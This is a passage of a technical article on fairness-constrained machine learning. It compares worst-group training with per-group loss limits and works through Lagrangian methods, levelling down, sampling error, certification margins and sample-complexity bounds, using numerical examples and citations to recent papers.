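The round counts assume that the learner finds the exact minimum of the weighted loss in every round. This is possible in linear regression, partly because both regulators use only non-negative weights, which keep the weighted squared loss convex. Classification error is not convex, so Diana and colleagues trained on the logarithmic loss instead. They describe the algorithm in such cases as a "principled heuristic". Neural networks are harder still, because their losses are not convex in the parameters even with squared or logarithmic loss.

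Even a perfect learner might not produce a good single model. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points and one parameter. The best single model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but it does not minimise the weighted loss for any choice of weights. The learner instead always picks one of two other models, each with a worst-case loss of 1.0. The game still works on average, because the right mixture of those two models has an expected loss below 0.6 on both points. But whichever model is drawn from the mixture has a loss of 1.0 on one of the points.

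Rahimi and colleagues describe the same obstacle for per-group bounds. Without convexity, the optimal multipliers guarantee only that the average losses of several near-best models meet the limits, and each of those models may break them. In the example with a limit of 0.30, λ_B = 0.125 makes models 1 and 2 equally good, and only their average meets the limit exactly. With a limit of 0.20 and λ_B = 0.20, model 2 is the single best choice and meets the limit without randomising.

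This problem may be mild for large networks. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Chamon and others that, in deep networks, the best value of the bounded problem is typically close to the best value reachable with multipliers. That result guarantees only that the trained model will, with high probability, nearly meet its limits.

Gradient methods may also stop in the wrong place. Most proofs for non-convex problems guarantee only a near-stationary point, where small changes to the parameters or the weights make almost no difference. Such a point can still have a high loss on some group. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (Khan and Xu, 2026) gives one of the fastest methods of this kind. For a smooth problem that is linear in the group weights, as group DRO is, its bound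 is on the order of 1/ε⁶ examples, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 64.

In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) prove more, but for a much smaller model. They study a single neuron, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed function. Near-stationarity is known to be too weak a guarantee even for this model. Their algorithm finds a neuron whose loss is bounded when the groups are weighted in the way that is hardest for the best neuron. Under certain assumptions about the inputs, that loss is at most a constant multiple of the best neuron's largest group loss, plus a small error. The constant is above 1, and no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce it to 1 in this setting, even with only one group. They also tried the algorithm's weight update, which accounts for how the weights have been changing, in language-model pre-training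 and found it promising, but the proof does not extend to models of that size.

### Meeting bounds in neural networks

People who train networks under limits usually alternate a gradient step on the parameters with a small change to the multipliers. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* that this adds negligible computation, because there are few multipliers and training already computes the losses they depend on. But the multipliers tend to overshoot. A multiplier keeps rising while its group is over the limit, so by the time the group gets under the limit, the multiplier is too high and pushes the model further than necessary. The multiplier then falls too far, and the group goes over the limit again.

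The traditional remedy is the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty proportional to the square of any excess over the limit. This penalty can also select single models that no multiplier can. An example is the previous section's fourth model, which has losses of 0.08 on A and 0.32 on B, when the limit is 0.32 and the penalty is 5 times the squared excess. Model 1 exceeds the limit by 0.08, so its score rises from 0.085 to 0.117. The other three models are within the limit, so models 2 and 3 still score 0.11 and 0.18, and the fourth scores 0.104. The fourth model therefore has the lowest score, even with every multiplier at zero.

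Many practitioners instead raise a group's multiplier by less if its excess has shrunk since the last step. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien proved that this method is closely related to the augmented Lagrangian. When the constraints are equalities, the two methods produce the same sequence of models, and for limits such as γ they can converge to the same solutions. This holds only if each update of the multipliers comes with a single gradient step on the model. For other training schedules, they recommend using the augmented Lagrangian directly.

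Boero and colleagues proved that the last model converges to a solution when training uses an augmented Lagrangian, so there is no need to average or randomise. They tested this on the COMPAS arrest records, with limits on how much a prediction may change when a protected attribute changes, not on group losses. Compared with the standard method, the multipliers were much steadier, and the last model was slightly more accurate and met the limits better. A randomised model from the standard method did about equally well, so the main gain was having only one model to deploy. The proof assumes that each round gets ever closer to the true minimum of the augmented loss, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. Rahimi and colleagues note that the size of the squared penalty needs tuning, and that a poor choice can make the training problem numerically difficult.

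Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) write in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* that there is still no agreed way to train networks under such constraints. They built a benchmark from US census data and used it to compare three recently proposed, previously unimplemented algorithms.

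## What is each group promised, and what if the promise cannot be kept?

A developer who has trained for the worst group can assure every group that its loss is at most γ*, and that no other available model has a lower maximum group loss. In the three-model example, both groups have a loss of 0.18. The developer can always give this assurance, because some model must have the lowest maximum. But γ* may still be unacceptable, since the assurance would be true even if the best available model were wrong 45% of the time for one group.

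A developer who trains under a per-group bound of 0.20 can promise each group a loss of at most 0.20, provided that some model meets the bound. This limit stays the same whatever other models might achieve.

### Checking the promise

An outsider can check a bound with only the model and a sample of cases from each group, and the only error is sampling error. A worst-group claim is harder to check because it compares the model with others that nobody has deployed. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, draw this distinction between theories of justice. One can tell from the actual distribution whether everybody has an equal share, or has enough, but must compare it with the alternatives to tell whether the worst-off do as well as possible.

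The developer can make this comparison easier by publishing the final group weights. A weighted average of group losses cannot exceed the largest of them, so the lowest weighted loss any model achieves is a lower limit on γ*. In the worst-group training run described earlier, the weight on B was 0.83 in round 6, and no model had a weighted loss below 0.18. With one training run at those weights, an auditor could confirm that every model has a loss of at least 0.18 on some group. The auditor would still need the training data and a learner that finds the exact minimum, and finding that minimum is not feasible for large neural networks.

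The two promises also respond differently when the data change. If better data lower γ*, retraining for the worst group reduces that group's loss, while a bound of 0.20 stays the same until someone changes it. If the data get worse, the worst-group promise still holds, but at a higher loss that people may not notice. They are more likely to notice when no model can meet the bound any longer.

A limit also gives no reason to reduce a group's loss once it is under the limit, except that the loss counts toward the average. With a limit of 0.45 on both groups, B's loss stays at 0.40, although model 2 would halve it.

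Neither promise covers individuals. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a group in which 95% of people have barely enough to live on and 5% have far too little, so the average is too low. In another group, 95% have slightly too little and 5% have a great deal, so the average is high enough. The second group would meet a minimum set on group averages, and the first would not. They recommend measuring the share of people in each group who have enough. Both training problems can use this measure if the loss is 1 for anyone whose harm exceeds a threshold and 0 for everyone else, although this loss is harder to minimise than a smooth one.

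### What the theorem for bounds covers

The bounds on training rounds given earlier concern losses on the training data. Agarwal and colleagues also prove a result about new people from the same population. With high probability, their algorithm either returns no model, in which case the limits are infeasible, or returns a randomised model ĥ for which

L(ĥ) ≤ L(h) + an error of order n^(−ω), for every model h that meets the limits, and

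L_g(ĥ) ≤ γ_g + an error of order n_g^(−ω), for every group g.

Here n is the number of training examples and n_g is the number from group g. The value of ω is at most 1/2 and depends on how flexible the models are. The errors also contain logarithmic factors. When ω is 1/2, four times as many examples roughly halve the error, so small groups get the weakest assurance.

A group's loss can therefore exceed its stated limit γ_g. The algorithm also loosens each limit slightly during training so that sampling error doesn't make it reject a model that meets the true limits. Someone who needs a loss of at most 0.20 has to train with a limit below 0.20.

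If the limits are only slightly out of reach, the algorithm may still return a model that exceeds them by no more than the error term, so getting a model back does not prove that the limits were feasible. In that case the first inequality guarantees nothing, because no model h meets the limits and can serve as a comparison.

Like the round counts, the theorem assumes a learner that finds the exact minimum. It covers only groups named in advance and people drawn from the same population as the training data. Its limits hold only on average over the random draw of a model, a problem that also arises in reinforcement learning.

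### Choosing the limits

How much the promise protects each group depends on how the limits are chosen. The table applies four ways of choosing them to the three-model example, with a single model used for everybody. The older model in the second row has losses of 0.12 on group A and 0.40 on group B.

| How the developer sets the limits | Limit on A | Limit on B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed standard of 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | No model qualifies |
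| Each group's loss under an older model | 0.12 | 0.40 | Model 1 |
| Each group's lowest achievable loss plus 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.23 | Model 2 |
| γ* plus 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Model 2 |

Of these, only a fixed standard starts from how much harm is acceptable. Goethals and colleagues point out that doctors and data scientists already have to agree on acceptable overall levels of harm, such as the share of early cancers that a test may miss, and could likewise agree on a level for each group. The right level depends on the use. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of face recognition, where a false match can lead to an unjustified arrest if police are looking for wanted people in a crowd, and a missed match can lead to deportation if a government is checking whether foreigners are complying with their visas.

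Someone also has to express the standard in terms of the training loss, which is sometimes simple. For example, *Feasible Learning* (Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a logarithmic loss of at most 0.51 on a case means the model gives the correct answer a probability of at least 0.6.

Limits taken from an existing model ensure that no group does worse than before. They are feasible if the old model is still available, since that model meets them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) similarly combines a concern for equality with a baseline for each group, so a model cannot achieve equality by pushing the better-off group below its baseline. But limits based on an old model also preserve old disadvantages. In the table, only A benefits from the new model. Its loss falls from 0.12 to 0.05, while B's stays at 0.40.

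Setting each group's limit at its lowest achievable loss plus a margin caps the group's regret, which is the extra loss it takes on by sharing a model with the others. This requires an extra training run for each group, and if the margin is too small, no shared model can meet every limit. In the example, a single model needs a margin of at least 0.05. A group's limit may be high because the data on that group are poor, but this method treats the high loss as a fact about the group.

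The last method starts by solving the worst-group problem, at least approximately, to find γ*. The randomised model from the earlier 100-round run meets a limit of 0.183, so that limit is feasible on the training data. The developer can then add slack to the limit and see how much average loss improves. Outsiders can check the resulting limit, but it depends on what the available models can do, so it may be far from an acceptable level of harm.

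### Levelling down and minimum rates

Many fairness methods require equal results across groups without setting a level for those results. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that requiring equality often harms one group without helping another, which philosophers call levelling down.

The paper's main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers can first relabel some uncertain Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when further relabelling would reduce accuracy too much, they can still close it by relabelling some white patients as low risk. This leaves more white patients without follow-up care and does not help any Black patients.

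Methods that maximise accuracy under an equality requirement tend to raise the worse-off group and lower the better-off one. Accuracy falls least when a method changes the predictions that the classifier is least sure about, and both groups contain such predictions. Moving the two groups towards each other therefore loses less accuracy than raising one all the way to the other's level. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a study of computer vision by Zietlow and others, in which most methods made the groups more equal but lowered the average recall (the share of true cases found) of every group.

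One proposal is minimum rate constraints, which require every group's selection rate, recall or precision to reach a stated minimum. If harm is defined as one minus the rate, these constraints limit the harm to each group. Lowering a better-off group's rate does not help meet them.

They demonstrate the difference on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. An ordinary classifier has a much lower selection rate, the share of people given a positive prediction, for women than for men. They varied the threshold for a positive prediction separately for each sex, and kept the classifiers that best traded off accuracy against either equal selection rates or a minimum selection rate. When the requirement was equal rates, men's rate fell steadily as the gap closed. When it was a minimum rate, women's rate rose until it reached men's, and then both rose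 together. The results were noisier but followed the same pattern when they used true negative rates, the share of actual negatives that the classifier labels correctly.

Levelling up reduced accuracy, and raising women's selection rate all the way to men's reduced it more than raising it only to the level the equality requirement would have given them. The smaller increase did not change men's selection rate or accuracy, and it reduced accuracy less than the equality requirement did, but it left a gap between men's and women's selection rates.

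All these results come from the training data, because the test results were noisier. Unlike the training methods described earlier, this one needs to know each person's sex when it makes a decision. With a single model and no separate thresholds, a minimum rate would not fully protect men either, because their rate could fall as far as the minimum if that helped accuracy. A separate limit at their current rate would prevent this.

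Worst-group training also does not reward levelling down, because raising a better-off group's loss cannot by itself reduce the largest loss. But when models tie on the largest loss, training can still select one that gives other groups a higher loss than necessary, as with model R.

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how common levelling down is in tables of personal data. They ran eight fairness methods on 44 tasks, some of which used the Adult dataset. Disadvantaged groups usually gained. Depending on the method, their selection rate rose by a large amount in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, while the rate for advantaged groups fell by a large amount in 31.3% to 62.5%. They call this a zero-sum tradeoff. But when they applied the best recent method only to the disadvantaged groups, those groups still gained, the advantaged groups lost nothing, and overall accuracy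 was about the same as when they applied it to everybody. The overall selection rate rose by only 0.01 on average. So the advantaged groups' losses were not necessary for the others' gains, which supports Mittelstadt and colleagues' argument, although the pattern was milder than in computer vision.

That remedy depends on being able to select more people. Goethals and colleagues, two of whom made the original argument, point out that a university with a fixed number of places can admit more people from one group only by admitting fewer from another. In that setting, they argue, levelling down would mean leaving places empty. Even without a cap, a developer who wants to equalise recall without lowering any group's may have to label everybody in the disadvantaged group as positive. Equalising precision without lowering any group's may be impossible.

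Hertweck and colleagues raise a moral objection. Suppose the minimum is 90%, and one group reaches 90% while another reaches 100%. This satisfies someone who cares only that every group has enough, but someone who thinks the gap itself shows unfair treatment will still want to test for equality. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes serve a wider purpose. They cite Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had decided whether same-sex couples could marry. They doubt that developers of fairness methods usually have such a purpose in mind.

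### When no model meets the limits

If the limits are infeasible, the bounded regulator never settles. In the three-model example with a limit of 0.15 and a step size of 1, every model puts B over the limit, so B's multiplier rises in every round. It reaches 0.25 after the first round and then climbs by 0.05 a round, while the learner chooses model 2 more than 60 times in a row. Once the multiplier passes 3.5, the learner starts to choose model 3 as well. Model 3 puts A over the limit as well as B, so A's multiplier starts rising too. In the long run, the learner chooses model 3 about 74% of the time and model 2 otherwise, and both multipliers keep growing.

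The average over that long run is a sensible compromise, with losses of about 0.159 on A and 0.185 on B. No other mixture has a smaller sum of squared excesses over the limit. In a neural network, however, the multipliers scale the gradient, so the steps grow as the multipliers do. Ramirez and colleagues warn that this can make training unstable. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) cites a similar problem in systems that learn by copying demonstrations, when the system fails to reach a set reward threshold for a long time.

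The group weights from worst-group training can prove that it is impossible to meet the same limit for every group. In round 3 of the earlier run, the lowest weighted loss any model could achieve was already 0.151, so no model or mixture of models could meet a limit of 0.15 for every group.

No such proof is available for neural networks. A final model that breaks its limits is weak evidence that they cannot be met, because training with multipliers does not guarantee a final model that meets them, as *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) notes. A multiplier that keeps rising after its group's loss has stopped falling is a better warning. The developer can then train a model on that group alone. If that model also misses the limit, the other groups are not the cause. If it meets the limit, the groups' limits may conflict. In the example,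 a model can meet a limit of 0.08 on A or 0.20 on B, but not both.

Agarwal and colleagues treat an unreachable limit as a reason to collect more data on the group or to find features that predict its outcomes better. They add that in some settings the fairest choice may be not to use the technology.

### Relaxing limits at a price

A developer who has to deploy something can let the training method loosen the limits. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, balance the benefit of relaxing each limit against a cost. With a squared cost, the problem for groups becomes

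minimise L(h) + (β/2) Σ_g u_g², subject to L_g(h) ≤ γ_g + u_g, with every u_g ≥ 0.

The method raises group g's limit by u_g, and β sets how heavily it penalizes that increase. Some choice always satisfies these constraints, because u_g can be as large as necessary. In the example with a limit of 0.15 and β = 10, model 1 scores 0.398, model 2 scores 0.123 and model 3 scores 0.189. The method chooses model 2 and raises B's limit to 0.20. It would choose model 1 if β were below about 0.83, and model 3 if β were above 200.

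*Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) applies the same idea to forecasts, with a limit on the error at each future time step. It relaxes each limit separately because it is hard to know before training how much any one limit will worsen overall performance, and this reason also applies to limits for groups.

*A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* derives the best relaxation, u_g = λ_g/β, for limits on the layers of a network. Applied to groups, this formula relaxes the limits with the largest multipliers most. The groups that lose the most protection are therefore those whose limits raise the average loss most.

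The method can also relax a limit even when a model meets it. Model 3 satisfies a limit of 0.18. But with β = 10, model 2 scores 0.112 and model 3 scores 0.18, so the method chooses model 2, and B's loss is 0.20. A developer who uses the method should therefore publish the relaxed limits, because the original ones no longer describe what the groups receive.

Ramirez and colleagues avoid this by leaving out average loss. Their method, Feasible Learning, limits the loss on every training example and accepts any model that meets all the limits. The relaxed version minimises only the sum of the squared relaxations, so the limits stay as they are if a model can meet them all. Each update also shrinks every multiplier slightly, which stops it from growing forever.

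A limit on every example also limits the average of every group, including groups nobody thought to name, though only for the training data. Such a limit is much more likely to be impossible to meet, since one wrong label may make it so. Ramirez and colleagues trained a network to guess people's ages from photographs, with a limit of zero error on each photograph. No model could meet this limit, because some photographs appeared twice with different ages.

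| Training method | Average squared error, new photographs | Largest squared error, new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.42 | 11.11 |
| Limits without relaxation | 0.47 | 12.39 |
| Limits with relaxation (price 0.001) | 0.38 | 11.42 |

Relaxing the limits brought average error below its level under ordinary training, but the largest error was still slightly higher. A relaxation penalty of 0.0001 reduced it to 10.78 but raised the largest error on the training photographs from 0.30 to 2.58. Several penalties worked well on this task, but Ramirez and colleagues report that finding a good one can take extensive tuning.

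## What changes when a group has little data?

The three-model example assumed that every group's loss was known. In practice a developer estimates it from a sample, which may include very few cases from a small group. Sagawa and colleagues had 56 photographs of waterbirds on land, and a company training a language model may have only a handful of annotators from a minority. Both approaches then rely on poor estimates. Under per-group bounds, these errors can mainly affect the small group's own limit, whereas under the worst-group objective the smallest group can weaken the whole guarantee.

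### How far off a group's loss can be

Suppose a model is wrong about 20% of a group and someone tests it on 200 members. The observed error rate will typically differ from 0.20 by about 0.028, which is the standard error, √(0.2 × 0.8/200). Testing a hundred times as many members, 20,000, would reduce the typical difference only tenfold, to about 0.0028.

That calculation assumes that someone chose the model before seeing the test data. Training picks the model that does best on the training data, so the training loss is usually too low, and more flexible models make it lower still. Diana and colleagues bound the gap using the VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that the available models can label in every possible way. (For linear classifiers with ten features, d is 11.) For a group with n_g training examples, the gap between training loss and true loss is, with probability at least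 1 − δ, at most of the order of

√((log(1/δ) + d log n_g) / n_g).

If d is larger than n_g, as it is for most neural networks, the bound is above 1 and so is useless. For simpler models it gives the same square-root rule as before.

Any group might have the largest loss, so the error in the worst-group guarantee is the largest of the groups' errors. Diana and colleagues note that the smallest group dominates this error. In the theorem by Agarwal and colleagues described earlier, the error in each group's limit depends on that group's own size. If group A has 10,000 examples and group B has 100, their errors are 0.01 and 0.10, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a limit of 0.20 on both, A's true loss is at most 0.21 and B's is at most 0.30. A developer who uses the worst-group objective can promise only that the largest loss is within roughly 0.10 of γ*.

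Under a per-group limit, noise in B's measured loss can still hurt A if the limit is tight. In the three-model example, model 2 has a true loss of exactly 0.20 on B. If the loss is an error rate and the developer tests on 200 members of B, model 2 will appear to break a limit of 0.20 in nearly half of all samples. The developer may then choose model 3, which raises A's loss from 0.10 to 0.18, even though model 2 actually meets the limit. With a limit of 0.25, model 2 passes about 96% of the time and model 1 almost never does. The worst-group objective has no limit to loosen, so the choice between models 2 and 3 depends on a difference of 0.02 in B's loss, which is smaller than the standard error of either measurement.

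### The largest of several noisy losses

Suppose ten groups all have a true error of 0.20, and a developer tests the model on 200 people from each. By chance, some observed errors will be below 0.20 and some above. The largest of the ten averages about 0.24, so the developer would report a worst-group error of about 0.24 although every group's true error is 0.20. Retesting the group that looked worst on new people would give an error of 0.20 on average.

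Checking the groups against a common limit has the same problem, because all ten pass only if the largest observed error is within the limit. With a limit of 0.22, a group passes if it has at most 44 mistakes in 200, which happens about 79% of the time. All ten pass only about 9% of the time, even though every group's true error rate is below the limit.

The bias is largest when the groups have similar true errors. If one group had a true error of 0.30 and the other nine stayed at 0.20, that group would nearly always have the largest observed error, which would be too high by only about 0.001 on average.

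Choosing among models has the opposite effect, because a developer who tests many models and keeps the one with the best worst-group score tends to keep one that was lucky. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) measured how large this effect can be when choosing among prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. They had Gemma 3 12B classify texts under an initial prompt, new prompts written by automatic search programs, and eleven edits of one line that only made the initial prompt more or less strict. They scored each prompt by its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive cases and on negative cases) in the worst group.

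To estimate the best gain that chance alone would produce, they resampled the test examples 4,000 times, shifted every prompt's gain so that its true value was zero, and recorded the best gain in each resample.

| Task and groups | Prompts compared | Best worst-group gain, in points | Average best gain by chance | Probability of such a gain by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, 8 identities mentioned | 36 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 74% |
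| Contradictory sentences, 10 genres | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.4% |
| Toxic comments, 6 languages | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 13% |

On the first task, the best of 36 prompts gained less than the best of 36 useless prompts would gain on average. Only the gain on contradictory sentences was clearly more than luck. The first task's worst group was also the least stable, staying worst in only 47% of resamples, compared with more than 90% on the other two tasks. Noise lowered the worst-group score by about 1.3 points on the first task and about 0.1 on the others. Every group in a test had the same number of examples, so these results did not come from one unusually small group.

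Marchenko and Somov then divided the examples from the contradiction task into groups at random, so that the groups differed only by chance. Of the 22 prompts from the search programs, 17 had a significant gain when all the examples were in one group, but none did with ten random groups. The prompts, their answers and the average gain were unchanged, but each group held a tenth of the data, so the uncertainty grew roughly with the square root of the number of groups. A test with many groups can therefore miss an improvement that a test with few groups would find.

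The worst-group score can also understate a real gain. In the six-language task, one prompt raised the score for Amharic, the worst language at the start, from 0.721 to 0.782. German fell from 0.777 to 0.745, a change within noise, and became the new minimum. The worst-group score therefore rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant, although Amharic's gain of 6.1 points was. Marchenko and Somov recommend reporting the gain for the group that started out worst alongside the gain in the worst-group score.

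Fixed limits apply to each language separately, but the verdict depends on where the limits are set. If every language had to score at least 0.74, the new prompt would fix the only failure, which is in Amharic. If the minimum were 0.75, the new prompt would fix Amharic but make German fail. German's score is uncertain by several points, so neither verdict would be reliable.

### Certifying a limit

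A developer who wants to be confident that every group meets its limit has to leave a margin for sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average can stray from its expected value, gives one for any loss between 0 and 1. If k groups must all be within their limits with probability at least 1 − δ, each group's observed loss has to be below its limit by

√(ln(k/δ) / (2n_g)).

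For ten groups of 200 people and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.115. To certify a limit of 0.22, the developer needs an observed error of at most 0.105 in every group, which will practically never happen if the true error is 0.20. At that true error, the limit would have to be about 0.36 for all ten groups to pass even half the time. To have the same chance with a limit of 0.22, the developer would have to test about 12,400 people from each group. Most of the margin comes from the size of the groups, not their number, since a single group of 200 would still need a margin of 0.087.

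The developer has to use cases that played no part in training, because the inequality assumes the model did not depend on them. A worst-group developer can use the same calculation to publish an upper limit on the largest group loss, but that limit does not show that the model is close to γ*.

High-confidence constraints build such a test into the training method. *Seldonian* algorithms, which Thomas and others introduced in 2019, let a user state a requirement such as a maximum probability of harm, and, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains, return a solution only if there is enough evidence that it meets the requirement. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use this approach to train language models to be helpful while limiting the average harmfulness of their answers, as scored by a separate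 cost model. Their method has three steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. On the first part, train a model to be as helpful as possible under a pessimistic version of the limit, which adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average.
3. On the second part, compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is within the limit, return the model. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

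The pessimism in the second step is necessary because a model whose true cost was exactly at the limit would pass a 95% test only about 5% of the time. Chittepu and colleagues widen the margin further because training checks the same data repeatedly, which makes the model look safer than it is. They tried the method on three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that it produced safe models with high probability. "Safe" means a low enough score from the cost model, so the guarantee does not cover harms that the cost model misses.

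The study uses a single limit on average harm. With per-group limits, the last step becomes a separate test for each group, and one tiny group can stop the method from returning anything. With ten groups at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality cannot certify a group of 50 for any limit below 0.23, even if the model makes no mistakes on that group. An exact calculation for error rates would certify a limit of about 0.10 in that case.

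Chittepu and colleagues' main method uses a bound based on Student's t-test, which gives a smaller margin. For a group of 200 with an observed error of 0.20, the margin would be about 0.074 instead of 0.115. But the bound assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples and can be badly wrong for small ones. If a model makes no mistakes on 50 people, the observed standard deviation is zero, so the margin is also zero and the t-test would certify the model as perfect.

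The formal guarantee is also weaker than it may sound. The method is guaranteed to return a model that breaks its limit in at most a share δ of all runs, and "No Solution Found" counts as safe. If every model the method trains is slightly over the limit and δ = 0.05, at most one run in twenty returns a model, but every model it returns breaks the limit. When the method returns nothing, the developer has to decide what to do. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that going back to the original model may be an option, but that model may itself treat the small group badly.

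### How many examples are enough?

So far the sample from each group has been fixed. A developer who can decide during training which groups to sample next needs far fewer examples. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, studies how many examples it takes to bring the largest group loss within ε of γ* for k groups and models of VC dimension d. Collecting enough data to measure every model accurately on every group takes about kd/ε² examples. Peng's algorithm needs about (d + k)/ε², apart from factors that grow more slowly, which is close to the best general bound mentioned earlier. The terms d and k are added instead of multiplied because data from all the groups is used together to find a good model, after which each group needs only enough data to check it.

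The algorithm resembles the worst-group regulator described earlier, except that it draws new examples in each round, with more from groups with high weights. A simple version would need about (d + k)/ε² examples in every round, for about 1/ε² rounds. The number of rounds depends on how widely the group losses can vary within a round. Peng therefore first runs a rougher version of the algorithm to rule out models that are very bad for any group. This reduces the range of losses from 1 to about 2√ε and the number of rounds to about 1/ε. Repeating this step brings the total number of examples down to nearly (d + k)/ε².

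This requires the developer to go back to the groups many times. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) note in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* that the number of rounds in all the algorithms with this rate grows at least as fast as some power of 1/ε. That may be easy for a company sampling from its own records, but not for a hospital that recruits patients once. If some model makes no mistakes, about log k rounds are enough, and the total number of samples falls to (d + k)/ε. Without adaptive sampling, the total is at least about dk/ε even in this case.

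Real labels usually contain mistakes. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, ask what happens between the extremes, when one classifier is the best for every group but some labels are wrong at random. This is a favourable case for both approaches, since the groups' interests do not conflict. With a single group, about d/ε examples are enough, as they would be with perfect labels if the noise level is constant. One might therefore hope for (d + k)/ε with k groups. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that this is impossible, even when every group's labels are equally noisy. The total is instead about

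d/ε + k × min(1/ε², d/ε).

The second term is the number of labeled examples needed for certification, which means checking that the model is good enough for each group. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, even the best classifier has an observed error of about 0.25. Distinguishing it from one with an error of 0.25 + ε is like distinguishing two coins with slightly different biases, which takes about 1/ε² tosses. The only way around this is to train a separate model for each group, which takes d/ε examples and so needs fewer if d is below 1/ε. Hanashiro and colleagues also show that checking the groups together saves essentially nothing over testing each one separately.

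For ten groups, d = 100 and ε = 0.05, the formulas give the following totals, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Situation | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption, enough data to measure every model on every group | kd/ε² | 400,000 |
| No assumption, sampling on demand | (d + k)/ε² | 44,000 |
| One classifier best for all groups, noisy labels, sampling on demand | d/ε + k × min(1/ε², d/ε) | 6,000 |
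| A perfect model exists, no adaptive sampling | kd/ε | 20,000 |
| A perfect model exists, sampling on demand | (d + k)/ε | 2,200 |

With noisy labels, the learner uses 2,000 of the 6,000 examples to find the classifier and 4,000 to certify it. At ε = 0.01, it would use 10,000 to find the classifier and 100,000 to certify it. These figures only illustrate how the number of examples needed grows, because Hanashiro and colleagues' proof that the learner cannot avoid this growth applies only when d and 1/ε are both at least 40 million.

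The algorithm fits a model to an equal mixture of all the groups. At most half of the groups can have an excess error of more than twice the average, so if the average is small, the model is good enough for at least half of them. The algorithm tests the model on each group, assigns it to the groups that pass, and repeats the process with the rest. Ten groups take at most four rounds. Different groups may end up with different classifiers, which is a problem if the law forbids using group membership in decisions. It is an open question whether similar results hold when a single classifier must serve every group.

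Hanashiro and colleagues give one bound for known targets, which work like per-group limits without an average loss to minimise, and another for an unknown worst-group benchmark. If η_g is the known target for group g, the testing takes about

Σ_g (ε + η_g)/ε²

examples, and every group ends up within ε of its own target. For the worst-group benchmark, the target for every group is γ*, which nobody knows in advance. The algorithm first guesses that γ* is zero and raises the guess by ε/2 until at least half of the remaining groups pass, keeping the earlier test data each time. The testing then takes about

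k(ε + γ*)/ε²

examples. If all the targets equal γ*, the two formulas agree, so not knowing γ* in advance costs only logarithmic factors. They differ when some groups are easier than others. Suppose that the best classifier has an error of 0.25 on one of the ten groups and of zero on the other nine, and that ε = 0.05. The first formula gives 300 examples and the second 1,200. The known targets also promise more to the nine easy groups, whose errors would be at most 0.05 instead of 0.30.

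Achieving low regret for every group is harder still. The learner must come within ε of each group's lowest achievable error without knowing that error, and Hanashiro and colleagues prove that this can take at least k√d/ε examples in addition to those otherwise needed. Setting each limit at a group's lowest achievable loss plus a margin therefore requires more data than using externally set limits.

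Developers often have only an ordinary sample of the population, which includes few people from rare groups. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, studies this case for overlapping groups, where one predictor must come within ε of the best available model on each group. If each person belongs to at most k groups and someone can list them, about (d + log k)/(pε²) examples are enough for every group that makes up at least a share p of the population. The number of groups has little effect on the sample size. With ten yes-or-no attributes, and a group for every combination of values on some of them, each person belongs to 1,024 groups, but log k is only about 7. The share p has a much larger effect, since a group half as common needs twice as large a sample. Without such a list, Okoroafor's general method needs a sample proportional to 1/p², so covering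 groups that make up 1% of the population multiplies the sample by 10,000 instead of 100.

### What helps

Large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly, including the data from small groups. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so the worst-group objective has nothing left to improve. A limit on the training loss has no effect either, because every group already meets it. Sagawa and colleagues had this problem with group DRO and found that it worked much better with stronger regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. They either penalised large parameters up to 10,000 times as heavily as usual or stopped training early. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group in new data.

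| Data and method | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Birds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Birds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour in photographs, usual settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Hair colour in photographs, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Hair colour in photographs, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
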